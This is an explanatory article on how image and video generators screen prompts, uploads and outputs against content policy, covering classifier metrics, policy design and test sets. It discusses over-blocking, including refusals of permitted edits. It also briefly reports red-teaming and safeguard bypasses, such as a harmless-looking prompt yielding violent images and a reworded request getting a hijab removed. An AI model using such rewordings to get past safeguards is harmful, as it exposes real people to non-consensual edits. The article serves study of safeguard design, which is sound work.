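# Checking generated images and video against content policy before users see them

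## What is checked before a generated image or video is shown

Services that generate images and video from a written request, or prompt, run automatic safety checks on the prompt, on any picture the user uploads with it, and on the result. These checks apply the service's content policy, the written rules on what it will and will not generate or show. An image that breaks the policy is called violating and one that complies is called benign, so the same image can be violating under one policy and benign under another. For example, OpenAI used technical measures to stop its older DALL·E image models from generating any picture of a public figure. It replaced this blanket rule with narrower ones when it launched a new generator in March 2025, according to the safety document released with it, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*. The new rules permit a photorealistic portrait of an adult politician,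 which the old rule prohibited.

People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Human reviewers cannot look at each one before it is shown, so software has to screen them quickly. The faster version of the newest model can finish a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, and checking the finished picture adds to that time.

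### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague at her desk and writes: "Put her on a beach, in summer clothes." OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, sets out the layers that such a request passes through. (OpenAI brought out Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.)

In the first layer, a large language model checks the request against the policy before anything reaches the image generator, and the service refuses the request if it conflicts with the policy. The beach request would probably pass because its wording is unremarkable.

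The next check examines the uploaded photograph and the prompt together. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model for this. The general term is guard model, which means a model that a developer has trained to judge content against a safety policy. Guard models usually take both images and text as input. Checking the two inputs together matters because an office portrait and a sentence about a beach are each harmless, but combined they amount to a request to undress a real woman to some degree. Whether that breaks the policy depends on how revealing the resulting image is, and the image has not been generated yet.

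The last layer is the output check. After the generator produces an image, the guard model examines it before the user sees it, and the service withholds the image if the model finds a violation. In the beach case, this is the first check that can tell whether "summer clothes" came out as a linen dress or as something close to nudity.

OpenAI uses the same guard model to check both inputs and outputs. This saves resources but makes the checks less independent. If the model misses an extremist emblem in an uploaded picture, it will likely miss it in the edited version too.

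Other large services follow much the same order. Google Cloud's documentation for image generation on Vertex AI, the platform through which businesses use Google's models, describes a model that may itself decline a request, a filter on the prompt and a filter on the generated image. It lists sexual content, violence and hate as filtered in both prompts and images, while toxic language, vulgar language and personal information such as card numbers are filtered only in prompts. A filter for people and faces, for customers whose settings exclude them, applies only to images. Checking the image makes sense here because a generator can add a passer-by to a street scene even if the prompt didn't ask for people. A service that checks both prompts and outputs can therefore check them for different things.

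When one of Google's filters stops a request or an image, the software interface returns a code that marks the block. When the model itself declines, it usually returns a text refusal with the ordinary code for a completed response, so anyone outside Google who counts only block codes will miss those refusals.

### Why the output needs its own check

A generated image or video can break the policy even when its prompt does not, because the generator has to supply every detail the prompt leaves out. The prompt "A man asleep in the bath", for example, leaves open how much of him is visible, how old he looks and what colour the water is. OpenAI notes in its 2025 addendum, in a passage on demographic bias, that generated images typically contain many details that the prompt does not specify.

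People also exploit the same gap deliberately. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT with a prompt that appeared harmless, and that OpenAI said it had acted on the finding. In one test described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the prompt check flagged the prompts behind 529 of 685 violating images and would have let through the prompts behind the other 156. OpenAI had designed the prompts to produce violations, so the test measures how often hostile requests get past the prompt check, not how often innocent requests produce violating images.

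Edits are the other reason, because the uploaded photograph may be entirely ordinary and the harm lies in what the edit changes. The person in the photograph has usually not taken part in the exchange. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026) estimated, from a sample, that Grok, the AI tool from Elon Musk's company, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after it gained a one-click editing feature, including some 23,000 of children. "Sexualised" was the Center's own category and does not match any service's policy exactly. Still, the figure gives an idea of how fast an editing tool can produce such images when its safeguards do not stop them.

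Checking the output can also prevent unnecessary refusals. A prompt about a battlefield may sound alarming but produce a picture that any policy would allow. A service that checked only prompts would have to refuse many such requests to be safe, while one that can inspect the result can generate the picture before deciding whether to show it.

The output check lacks context. For example, an edited image of a woman on a beach does not show whether she is a real person or whether she agreed to the edit. A guard model that receives only the final image has to infer this from how the image looks, which is a reason to also give it the prompt and the uploaded photograph.

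### Two kinds of preview

In these checks, a preview is a generated image or video that has not yet been released to the user. Previews take two forms, which create quite different situations for a safety team.

A service can check the finished output, holding it back until the check is done. This way, the service checks exactly what it would release, and the user sees nothing if the output fails. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the check. A video has many frames and often sound, so there is more to check than in an image.

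The other is the partial picture that some services display while generation is still running. Its appearance depends on the generator. Diffusion models, such as DALL·E, start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so the whole picture emerges gradually from a blur. Autoregressive models, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o in 2025, produce an image as a sequence in which each part depends on the parts before it. With either type, the user sees an early version before the service can check the final image. If that version was already recognisable, blocking the final image comes too late, and the user may have taken a screenshot. Early versions are also harder to judge, because a flesh-coloured smear could become a nude or something harmless, such as a peach.

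OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes an output check on the final image. This does not imply that the check also covers partial images.

### The measures, from one table

Each check relies on a classifier, a program that tests whether an item meets one fixed criterion, such as showing a realistic open wound. Many classifiers output a score, for example between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the item is more likely to meet the criterion. The service sets a threshold and blocks every image that scores above it.

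In a hypothetical test, careful human reviewers establish which of 1,000 images violate the policy. The output check then runs on all 1,000.

| | The check blocks it | The check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violating** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Benign** | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are violating before any check acts on them: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

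Recall is the share of violating images that the check catches. If it catches 80 violating images (true positives) and misses 20, recall is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

Precision, the share of blocked images that actually violated the policy, is 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign images that the check wrongly blocks. In the table, it is 45 / (45 + 855) = 5%. It is easily confused with the share of blocked images that are benign (one minus precision), which is 36% in the table. Both percentages count the same 45 images, and a developer can accurately report whichever sounds better.

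F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a check that blocks everything cannot have a high F1. But F1 does not count the 855 correctly released images, and it gives a missed violation the same weight as a wrongful block, though a service or the public would seldom weigh them equally.

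All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Suppose the team keeps the same classifier but lowers the threshold, and the check then catches 90 of the violating images but also blocks 135 of the benign ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false-positive rate triples to 15%, and precision drops to 90 / 225, or 40%.

Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, and this misleads people more often. If the original check, with its 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, screens a million images of which only 1,000 are violating, it catches 800 of them and wrongly blocks 49,950 of the other 999,000. Precision falls from 64% to about 1.6%, and F1 from 0.71 to 0.03, even though the check is just as good at distinguishing violating images from the rest. Developers tend to test on sets that contain far more violations than ordinary traffic does, so the precision they measure will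 not carry over to the live service. OpenAI warns in its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that its test prompts do not reflect what users normally send.

OpenAI's 2025 addendum reports two further measures, not_unsafe and not_overrefuse, which apply to the whole system rather than a single classifier. OpenAI words them as questions about whether the system produces output that violates the policy and whether it refuses a request that complies with it. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Not_unsafe is how often the system avoids showing violating output. If the output check in the table is the only safeguard, 20 of the 1,000 attempts show a violating image, so not_unsafe is 980 / 1,000 = 0.98. Not_overrefuse is how often the system avoids blocking permitted output, which here is 855 / 900 = 0.95. The addendum gives no formula, so these denominators are based on the natural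 reading of OpenAI's questions.

The not_unsafe score depends heavily on its denominator. Dividing by the 100 violating images instead of all 1,000 would give 0.80, which is recall. Without the output check, not_unsafe would still be 0.90, because 900 of the images were benign. A high score may therefore reflect a generator that rarely produces violations, a check that catches them, or an easy set of prompts. OpenAI's Images 2.0 card reports recall and the share of safe outputs separately, so readers can distinguish some of these causes.

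### Who pays for each error

The 20 false negatives and the 45 false positives affect different people. When a violating image gets through, it harms the viewer, who may not have wanted to see it, or the person depicted, who may not know that it exists. Over-blocking, which means refusing or blocking content that the policy allows, affects the user, who may be a nurse who wanted a wound-care diagram or a novelist who wanted a murder scene for a cover. The user usually loses a minute, but the loss can be larger where blocks feed into decisions about accounts. Under its biological-risk policy, OpenAI uses its guard model's findings as one signal of ongoing misuse and suspends some accounts based on such signals.

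If nearly all of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images are benign, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would block about 4 million permitted images every week. The people affected would notice at once, and some would complain. Someone whose face appears in a stranger's edited picture often has nothing to complain about until the picture circulates. A team that relies on user complaints will therefore hear much more about over-blocking than about images that should have been blocked.

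Developers sometimes openly choose which error to favour. For its 2025 launch, OpenAI did not allow edits of uploaded photographs showing photorealistic children, so it built a classifier to detect them and tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. Recall for children was 97% and precision was 80%, so one in five of the test images it labelled as a child was mislabelled. As a result, the service could refuse to edit a young-looking adult's photograph of themselves.

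## Turning a written policy into decisions a classifier can make

Companies write content policies for people to read. A sentence such as "we do not allow graphic violence" tells a user roughly what to expect, but two careful reviewers could apply it to the same pictures and disagree about many of them, because one counts a boxer's bloody nose and the other doesn't. A classifier trained on their answers would learn these inconsistencies along with the rule. So before training or buying a classifier, the team has to turn the policy into classifier targets, the exact questions that its classifiers will answer.

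### From a sentence to a question

The team starts by splitting the policy into categories. OpenAI reports test results for its Images 2.5 models in nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing and "other". The "other" category includes religious figures, religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to trick the safeguards. Those attempts are a poor target for an image classifier because they are user actions that may leave no trace in the finished picture.

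Next, the team defines what counts in each category. Whether reviewers can agree depends on the wording. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model behind the Moderation API, a free service that screens text and images for other companies. It defines sexual content as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement". Reviewers can't see the maker's intent in an image, so they have to guess. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, avoid much of the guessing by asking whether an image exposes genitalia, an anus or a woman's nipples. Two reviewers will usually agree on the answer. But the answer is also yes for Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* and many breastfeeding leaflets, so a definition this concrete needs exceptions.

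Policies usually make exceptions for medicine, news, art, satire and fiction. OpenAI said in its March 2025 addendum that it generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts". It also lets users generate hateful symbols in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, as long as the images don't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas.

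A classifier can often tell a cartoon from a photograph, so the distinction between drawn and photorealistic gore is workable. The "certain contexts" are harder because the addendum does not list them, and somebody has to do so before reviewers can label any images. Hateful symbols are between these two in difficulty because the image only sometimes shows the context. A museum case and caption explain why a swastika is there, but a swastika flag on a bedroom wall could come from a film about a radicalised teenager or from an admirer of the Nazis. The prompt may mention a history lesson, but that doesn't settle the question because an admirer could write the same thing.

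Satire needs particular care because OpenAI's documents treat it differently. The addendum lists satire among the uses that its looser rule on public figures allows, while the Images 2.5 card lists religious satire among the things to guard against. Both positions may be defensible, but a labeller looking at a cartoon of a politician dressed as a prophet needs to know which one applies.

A yes-or-no answer also throws away how bad the picture is, so many policies grade severity. The Moderation API has a category for violence, which covers death, violence and physical injury, and another for the same things in graphic detail. A service for adults could block only the graphic category and a service for teenagers could block both. A team that wants finer control might grade photorealistic injuries like this:

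| Level | What the image shows | General service | Children's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury | Show | Show |
| 1 | Bruise, graze or small cut | Show | Show |
| 2 | Open wound or heavy bleeding | Show if medical or news | Block |
| 3 | Exposed organs or dismemberment | Block | Block |

The scale is hypothetical, but without something like it, a policy can end up cruder than intended. Song and colleagues use a single yes-or-no question for real graphic violence, covering everything from bleeding to corpses, so a rule based on the answer can't block a severed limb without also blocking a child's bleeding knee. They divide weapons more finely, with separate questions for modern weapons, everyday tools such as kitchen knives, and toys. Their policy for schools and children blocks all of these, including lightsabers.

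Severity can also determine what happens after a block. When an uploaded image matches known child abuse material, OpenAI rejects it, reports it to the US clearing house for such material and bans the account, a response that would be excessive for a film poster with too much blood on it.

Some images will stay doubtful however well the team writes its definitions, so the team has to decide in advance how to label them. OpenAI's classifier for photorealistic people leans towards "child" when an age is unclear. It also has a rule that a photograph containing both an adult and a child counts as "child". Without that rule, a family portrait would have two correct answers and labellers would split between them. The team separately chooses the score at which an answer becomes doubtful.

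### Recording facts before judging them

Song and colleagues separate what an image shows from whether the policy allows it. Annotators first list each image's attributes, which are factual features such as an exposed breast, a medical setting or a cigarette. For each category in the policy in force, a written rule then turns those attributes into a decision to block or pass the image. The service blocks the image if the decision in any category is to block, and otherwise shows it.

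Their scheme has 53 attributes in seven categories. Most, such as an exposed nipple or a visible licence plate, are triggers that can lead to a block. The rest, such as a news photograph or a classroom display, are exemptions that can cancel a trigger. A trigger's effect depends on the policy. For example, the policy for a family social network blocks cannabis, while the policy for places where cannabis is legal allows it.

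Keeping an image's recorded attributes separate from the rule that labels it makes policy changes easier. Suppose a service decides in June to allow nudity in classical painting. If its reviewers had recorded only "violating" or "benign", they would have to look at every nude in the collection again. If they had recorded attributes, the team could edit one line of the rule and recompute all the labels in seconds. Wrong decisions are also easier to diagnose, because either someone recorded a fact incorrectly or the rule gave the wrong result from correct facts. A subject expert, such as a doctor, can correct the facts without having an opinion on the rule.

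Song and colleagues use the rules to produce correct answers for PolicyShiftBench, their test of whether guard models follow a changed policy. The guard model they train reads the policy as text and answers directly. A service could instead run the rules live, using a classifier to identify each attribute, but the classifiers' mistakes would then become inputs to the rules.

Blocking an image whenever any category check flags it increases the share of benign images blocked. If each of seven checks wrongly blocks 1% of benign images, and their mistakes are independent, a benign image has a 0.99^7, or about 93.2%, chance of passing all of them. The whole system therefore blocks about 6.8% of benign images. Real mistakes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but over-blocking is still likely to rise with each added category.

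### One diagram under three policies

A leaflet on breast self-examination might include a line drawing of a woman, bare to the waist, with one hand on her breast and arrows showing how to move the fingertips. Under Song and colleagues' scheme, annotators should mark the attributes "exposed nipples" and "medical or educational purpose" as true, and the others in the nudity category as false. The diagram is not a recognised work of art, and the nudity does not come from a sport or a cultural custom.

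The catalogue includes a general policy for social media, a medical reference policy and a strict family policy, which can stand in for a children's service. Their rules treat the diagram as follows:

| Policy | The part of the rule that matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| General | Block exposed nipples unless the context is artistic, cultural or sporting | Block |
| Medical | Block exposed nipples unless the context is medical or educational | Show |
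| Children's | Block exposed nipples | Block |

The children's result is deliberate, because that policy's written description rules out medical exceptions. A school nurse who objects disagrees with the policy, and a better classifier could not settle that disagreement.

The general result looks like a mistake. The description of the general policy allows medical and educational content, but the rule has no medical exemption, so the diagram fails. Adding "or medical" to the list of exemptions would fix this. The general policy on drugs has the same gap. Its description allows substances in educational settings, but its rule blocks hard drugs in any setting, so an anti-drug poster showing a syringe and a burnt spoon would also fail. Training a classifier on these labels would teach it to block health leaflets, and testing one on them would count a correctly allowed leaflet as an error. A team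 can find such gaps early by collecting one image for every exception in the written policy and running the rules on those images before labelling anything else.

The medical result is less secure than it looks. One of the attributes is a sexually suggestive act, and the examples given for it include caressing, so an annotator in a hurry could apply it to a picture of a hand on a bare breast. The medical policy blocks suggestive acts with no medical exemption, so that one label would block the kind of picture the policy is meant to allow.

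The medical policy also has a more serious fault. A single attribute covers both the nudity of children and their sexualisation, and the policy exempts that attribute in medical contexts. The exemption is meant for images such as a paediatric textbook's picture of an unclothed child with a rash, but it also allows sexualised images of children, which such a textbook never needs. The remedy is to split the attribute in two and exempt only nudity in medical contexts.

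A policy also needs a rule for attributes that annotators cannot settle. Song and colleagues treat these as absent and call this conservative. It is conservative for exemptions, since an image of uncertain medical purpose gets no medical exemption. It is permissive for triggers, because if nobody can tell whether a blurred shape is a nipple, the nipple is treated as absent and the image may pass. No attribute stayed unsettled in their data, so the choice did not affect their labels. It would matter every day in a live output check, and a cautious service would probably want to count uncertain triggers as present in its most serious categories.

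### Giving each rule to a check that can see the evidence

A check can enforce a rule only if it receives the information the rule depends on. OpenAI's 2025 policy banned editing photographs of children but still allowed the service to generate a photorealistic child from a written description, within its other safety rules. The finished pictures could look identical, so only a check that sees the upload can enforce the ban. To enforce OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists, a check mainly needs the artist's name, which is in the prompt. Realistic gore is best judged in the finished image.

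Automatic checks lack the evidence to enforce some rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the addendum that people may use the generator to bully someone in ways that only the intended recipient would recognise. For example, a picture of a woman holding a pineapple might be a cruel joke about something that happened at her school. Such images can be caught only if the person targeted complains.

Google Cloud publishes unusually specific information about which check handles what. Its documentation maps each numerical support code from the Vertex AI filters to a category and to the prompt or the image. A selection:

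| Category | Code for a prompt | Code for an image |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 61493863 | 56562880 |
| Hate | 57734940 | 22137204 |
| Dangerous content | 62263041 | None |
| Personal information | 92201652 | None |
| People or faces | None | 39322892 |

When customers complain about blocked pictures, a developer can use the codes to find out whether the prompt or the generated picture triggered the block. If most of the violence codes are 61493863, the prompt filter is blocking requests because of their wording, and some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

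The codes don't always mean what their names suggest. The "child" codes mark images or prompts involving children where the customer's settings or permissions don't allow them, so a toy shop could receive many of these codes without anyone doing anything wrong. Another code covers "celebrity or child", so a developer who receives it cannot tell which one the filter found.

The gaps in the image column matter more, because a generator can draw a parcel with a home address on it or a labelled diagram of a bomb, and Google has no image code for "personal information" or "dangerous content". Its image codes for "prohibited content" and "other" might cover such pictures, but Google describes both too vaguely for a customer to tell.

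OpenAI's Moderation API leaves a wider gap, because all 13 of its categories apply to text but only six also apply to images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence, and three kinds of self-harm. Harassment, hate, the threatening versions of both, illicit advice, violent illicit advice, and sexual content involving minors are text only. A small company that used the API as its only output check could therefore miss an antisemitic caricature with no blood or nudity. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a separate tool for detecting abuse material, which the tool's model card (2026) describes as an image classifier.

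Even when a category covers images, its definition may have been written for text. One of the self-harm categories applies when "the speaker" expresses an intention to self-harm. A photograph of a bandaged arm has no speaker, so it is unclear what an image would have to show to qualify.

The accuracy figures have the same bias toward text. For each category, OpenAI gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precise a classifier stays as it catches more of the violations. A perfect score is 1. On text, the scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.875 for violence. They also depend on how common violations were in the test data, so they are a rough guide to which categories are hard. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024, and the document, dated June 2026, contains no equivalent figures for images. The 0.875 score therefore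 doesn't show how accurately the classifier detects violence in generated pictures.

### Remaking a text policy for pictures

OpenAI had a policy on biological risk for its text models before it had an image generator that could draw legible technical diagrams. Images 2.0, released in April 2026, could render dense text and accurate infographics. OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to produce images that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert assessed the results for OpenAI and found that a limited number were accurate enough to potentially help.

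OpenAI responded by treating the model as though it had high capability in biology, the level that triggers stronger safeguards under its framework. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological-risk policy, which its guard model applies to both inputs and outputs.

The card does not describe how the image version differs from the text version, but the two would need to differ because an image can convey a protocol without writing it all out. A written protocol lists its steps in order. An infographic can spread the same steps across arrows, labels and drawings of equipment, and can give a quantity only through a picture of a marked flask. If a definition refers to "instructions" or "a description of the method", a reviewer can't be sure whether the flask counts. Wrongly flagging a harmless image is just as likely as missing a dangerous one, because a school biology poster and a dangerous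 diagram may share most of their visual features.

To test the guard model on the new policy, OpenAI assembled 772 images that fell into this risk category. It described recall and precision as "comparable" to those of its text-based systems but gave no figures. OpenAI also did not report how many of the images were benign, and if very few were, almost any classifier would have high precision. The result is evidence that OpenAI wrote and tested a policy, but it is very little evidence of how well the check works.

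For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests made for language models. It told the generator to draw its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. Neither version of the model crossed OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. The company kept the image policy as a precaution and again reported "comparable" accuracy, but this time it didn't give the number of images.

### What "undressing" was taken to mean

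The biological policy began when an expert looked at outputs and found a harm that the existing rules might not have covered. No such finding seems to have shaped the rules on clothing. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test in which its reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four AI assistants an image of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove it. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini first responded that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but it produced an image of the woman with uncovered hair when Bhuiyan asked it to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude, which does not generate images, responded that it would not make the edit anyway. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports the same outcome for the three image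 tools.

Bhuiyan then asked the chatbots to remove other garments. ChatGPT and Gemini both removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, though Gemini removed the turban only after a reworded request. But ChatGPT and Grok declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's explanation was that a hijab is a head covering, while removing a dress would expose the body. Grok's reply described the hijab edit as a simple change of clothing or hair, and offered a "less explicit version" of the dress edit that might leave the woman in underwear.

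On this evidence, "undressing" meant exposing the parts of the body that sexual-content rules cover. That definition has an obvious origin in the Grok scandal. In January 2026, Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) relayed the BBC's examples of women whom Grok had put into bikinis without their consent. X, the social network on which Grok runs, responded by restricting edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A rule written in response to that scandal would cover exposed skin. But for a woman who wears a hijab in front of strangers, the exposure that matters may be her hair, and ChatGPT itself wrote later in the conversation that showing it could be a meaningful violation of her privacy or religious practice.

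The test used only a handful of requests, which can show that an edit is possible but not how often it succeeds. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so nobody was exposed. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) mentions refusals of only "some" requests to remove dresses, so the assistants may not have refused these requests consistently. An assistant's explanation of its own refusal is also generated text and may not match its developer's written policy. OpenAI, Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, declined to comment.

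Other evidence suggests that the edit is common. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. If the tools did this unasked, as the letter suggests, a prompt check would not have caught it. SmarterArticles also reports that in September 2026 a French politician, Julien Odoul, posted an AI-altered photograph of a stranger in which loose hair, a sleeveless top and trousers replaced her headscarf and long dress.

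The assistants failed in different ways. If ChatGPT's and Grok's explanations reflect their rules, those rules didn't count a hijab as clothing that needs protection, and a more accurate classifier would have applied the same incomplete rules more consistently. Gemini's stated rule did cover head coverings, but its safeguard failed when the request no longer mentioned one. This suggests that the safeguard depended on the request's wording and that nothing compared the result with the original.

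A rule on undressing needs that comparison. An output check limited to the final picture would detect only a woman with brown hair, which no ordinary policy prohibits. The relevant fact is the difference between two images, so the attribute has to take both as input: "the person wore a head covering in the upload and does not in the result". The attributes that Song and colleagues define each describe a single image. Their category for cultural and religious sensitivity covers pork, beef, alcohol, tattoos, insulting gestures and taboo acts such as wearing shoes on a tatami mat, but not religious dress. The main weakness of the method is that a rule can act only on the attributes somebody thought to record.

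Adding the attribute would still leave open which edits to allow. A woman who has stopped wearing a hijab may want to update her old photographs, and a costume designer may want to see an actor without a nun's habit. An outright ban would block both edits, and a classifier couldn't apply an exception for consent because neither picture shows whether the person agreed.

### Narrow rules and broad bans

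Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) argues for narrow rules. Jang led model behaviour at OpenAI when it launched 4o image generation, and describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to more precise rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang argues that broad restrictions always feel safest to the people who write them, because they can easily picture the harm they prevent but never hear about the jokes, lessons or designs that refusals block. Staff at an AI company are also poor judges of what others will want to make, and Jang reports that each launch brought uses they had not imagined.

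Without clear guidelines, the model had earlier refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. Jang accepts that hate symbols are painful but argues that a total ban would also erase educational and cultural uses. OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted, so it didn't have to decide who was important enough to protect. Jang made an exception for anything involving people under 18, where OpenAI chose the stricter option.

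The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that the change may have been driven not only by a maturing philosophy but also by competition from Grok, which placed almost no restrictions on images, and by shifting political attitudes in the United States. That may well be right. Such motives don't make the argument about over-blocking wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether OpenAI measured the harm that its narrower rules let through.

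A narrow rule may need evidence that the check does not have. Suppose 1,000 users upload a photograph and ask to see the person in it wearing a bikini. In 800 cases the user is that person or has their permission, and the policy forbids only the other 200. The service can block everything and wrongly refuse 800 users, or allow everything and harm 200 people who never used it. A better classifier cannot help, because the finished pictures look alike whether or not the person in them gave permission. If the service judges the harm to each of the 200 to be more than four times as bad as the loss to each of the 800, the broad ban is the better policy. For sexualised pictures of strangers, most people would put the ratio far higher.

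After the Grok scandal, British ministers proposed holding chatbot providers responsible for preventing illegal or harmful content, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026). A provider that is responsible for such images has less reason to allow an edit that might violate its policy.

Jang's approach works best where the exception is visible in the image. A check can recognise an anatomical chart, a cartoon or a museum label most of the time, and a blanket ban on nudity or swastikas would block them all for little gain. Where the exception depends on consent or on a private history between two people, the service has to get the missing fact another way or do without the exception. OpenAI's own rules roughly followed this pattern in 2025. They made exceptions for hateful symbols in educational contexts but none for edits to photographs of children.

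However, applying a rule to every user does not make up for a missing definition. X's January restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers, but it concerned revealing clothing. It did not cover requests to uncover a woman's hair, and Grok carried out such a request nine months later.

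## Building and labelling a test set

Once a team has turned a policy into a list of precise questions, it needs a test set to measure how often a classifier gets them right. A test set is a collection of images, or prompts for generating them, that people have already labelled as violating or benign. The choice of items matters because the same classifier can look excellent on one collection and useless on another.

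### What the set has to contain

Blatant violations and ordinary harmless pictures are the easiest items to collect, but almost any classifier can tell a severed arm from a fruit stall. Most mistakes concern images close to the line that the policy draws, or harmless images that resemble violations. Under the hypothetical rules on injury in the previous section, a general service might collect these:

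| Kind of item | Example | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | Photorealistic severed arm | 150 |
| Violation near the boundary | Deep open wound in a holiday snapshot | 150 |
| Permitted, near the boundary | The same wound in a first-aid manual | 150 |
| Benign but looks risky | Toddler covered in strawberry jam | 300 |
| Clearly benign | Fruit stall | 3,000 |

The number of test images needed depends on how precise the results must be. If a classifier catches 45 of 50 violating images, its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from 79% to 96%. If it catches 270 of 300, the interval narrows to between 86% and 93%. The team needs enough images in every category, because recall on nudity can't be used to estimate recall on hate symbols. It should also store each edited image with the upload it was made from, so that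 it can later test checks that compare the two.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why benign look-alikes matter in a test set. It tests whether safety classifiers recognise images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a forged record or a cheerful poster with dangerous medical advice. The test used 500 harmful images and 200 benign ones in the same formats. Google's guard model ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the benign ones, so its flags barely distinguished between the two.

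Most of the other classifiers flagged none of the 200 benign images, but that result is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. That rate would be far too high for a service that makes billions of mostly harmless pictures. With no errors on 3,000 benign images, the upper limit drops to about 0.1%.

### Four sources of items

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system. OpenAI (2025) had vetted outsiders try to get around the safeguards of 4o image generation, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that it could rerun. Attackers find tricks that policy writers didn't think of. But the resulting test set reflects the habits of the people who took part and the weaknesses of the system they attacked, so a newer system may pass the whole test and still fail against new tricks.

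Writing synthetic prompts from the policy gives more even coverage. Zhu and colleagues crossed five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence, with ten areas of risk, and had language models draft 750 requests to fill the grid. A model reviewed the drafts and sent weak ones back for up to three revisions. Five people then judged each surviving request, and 669 requests got at least four approvals. A grid like this includes rare harms that a team might wait years to see in practice, but it misses harms that the policy doesn't cover. Nobody writing prompts from a rule about exposed skin would have thought to ask for a hijab to be removed.

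Only samples of real traffic show what people actually ask for and how often. However, finding violations this way takes a lot of reviewing. If one image in 1,000 violates policy, reviewers would have to look at about 300,000 to find 300. Teams therefore pick out the interesting cases, and the sample no longer represents traffic. For example, the system card for GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI released in November 2025, reports results on "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations chosen to resemble challenging examples from real use rather than typical ones. Existing safeguards also affect traffic, since users stop typing words that get them refused.

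The last option is to generate images with a model that doesn't refuse, either the service's own generator with its safeguards off or a downloadable open model. This produces violating images cheaply, but only those the model can draw. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, found that the open generator PixArt-alpha produced explicit images for only 21% of explicit prompts, compared with 98% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a test set made with PixArt-alpha would be short of nudity.

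Such a set also contains many images that the prompt check would have prevented. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, these made up 529 of the 685 violating images. If an output check caught 95% of those but only 60% of the other 156, its recall over the whole set would be 87%. In the live service, the generator would never receive the flagged prompts, so the output check's recall would be 60%.

Mixing sources doesn't remove these distortions, but a team can record where each item came from and report results for each source separately. Random traffic is best for estimating over-blocking and the base rate of violations. The other sources supply the violations needed to measure recall.

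### One generator, two very different scores

Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator from 2023, produced risky images for 82% of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. In *T2ISafety*, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Shi and colleagues, about 17% of the same generator's images were unsafe when tested for toxic content. Differences in scoring and coverage explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt if either was risky, and they included copyright and political content. But even in the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* category where the generator did best, 66% of prompts produced at least one risky image.

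The prompts probably explain much of the rest. Li and colleagues took theirs from public collections of what people had typed into image generators. They removed duplicates and used language models to sort the remaining 70,000 prompts into 12 tasks and 44 categories covering toxicity, privacy and fairness. Their test uses 2,669 of these prompts, with about 300 for each toxicity and privacy task. They also had people label 68,000 images, some generated and some from the web or existing photo collections.

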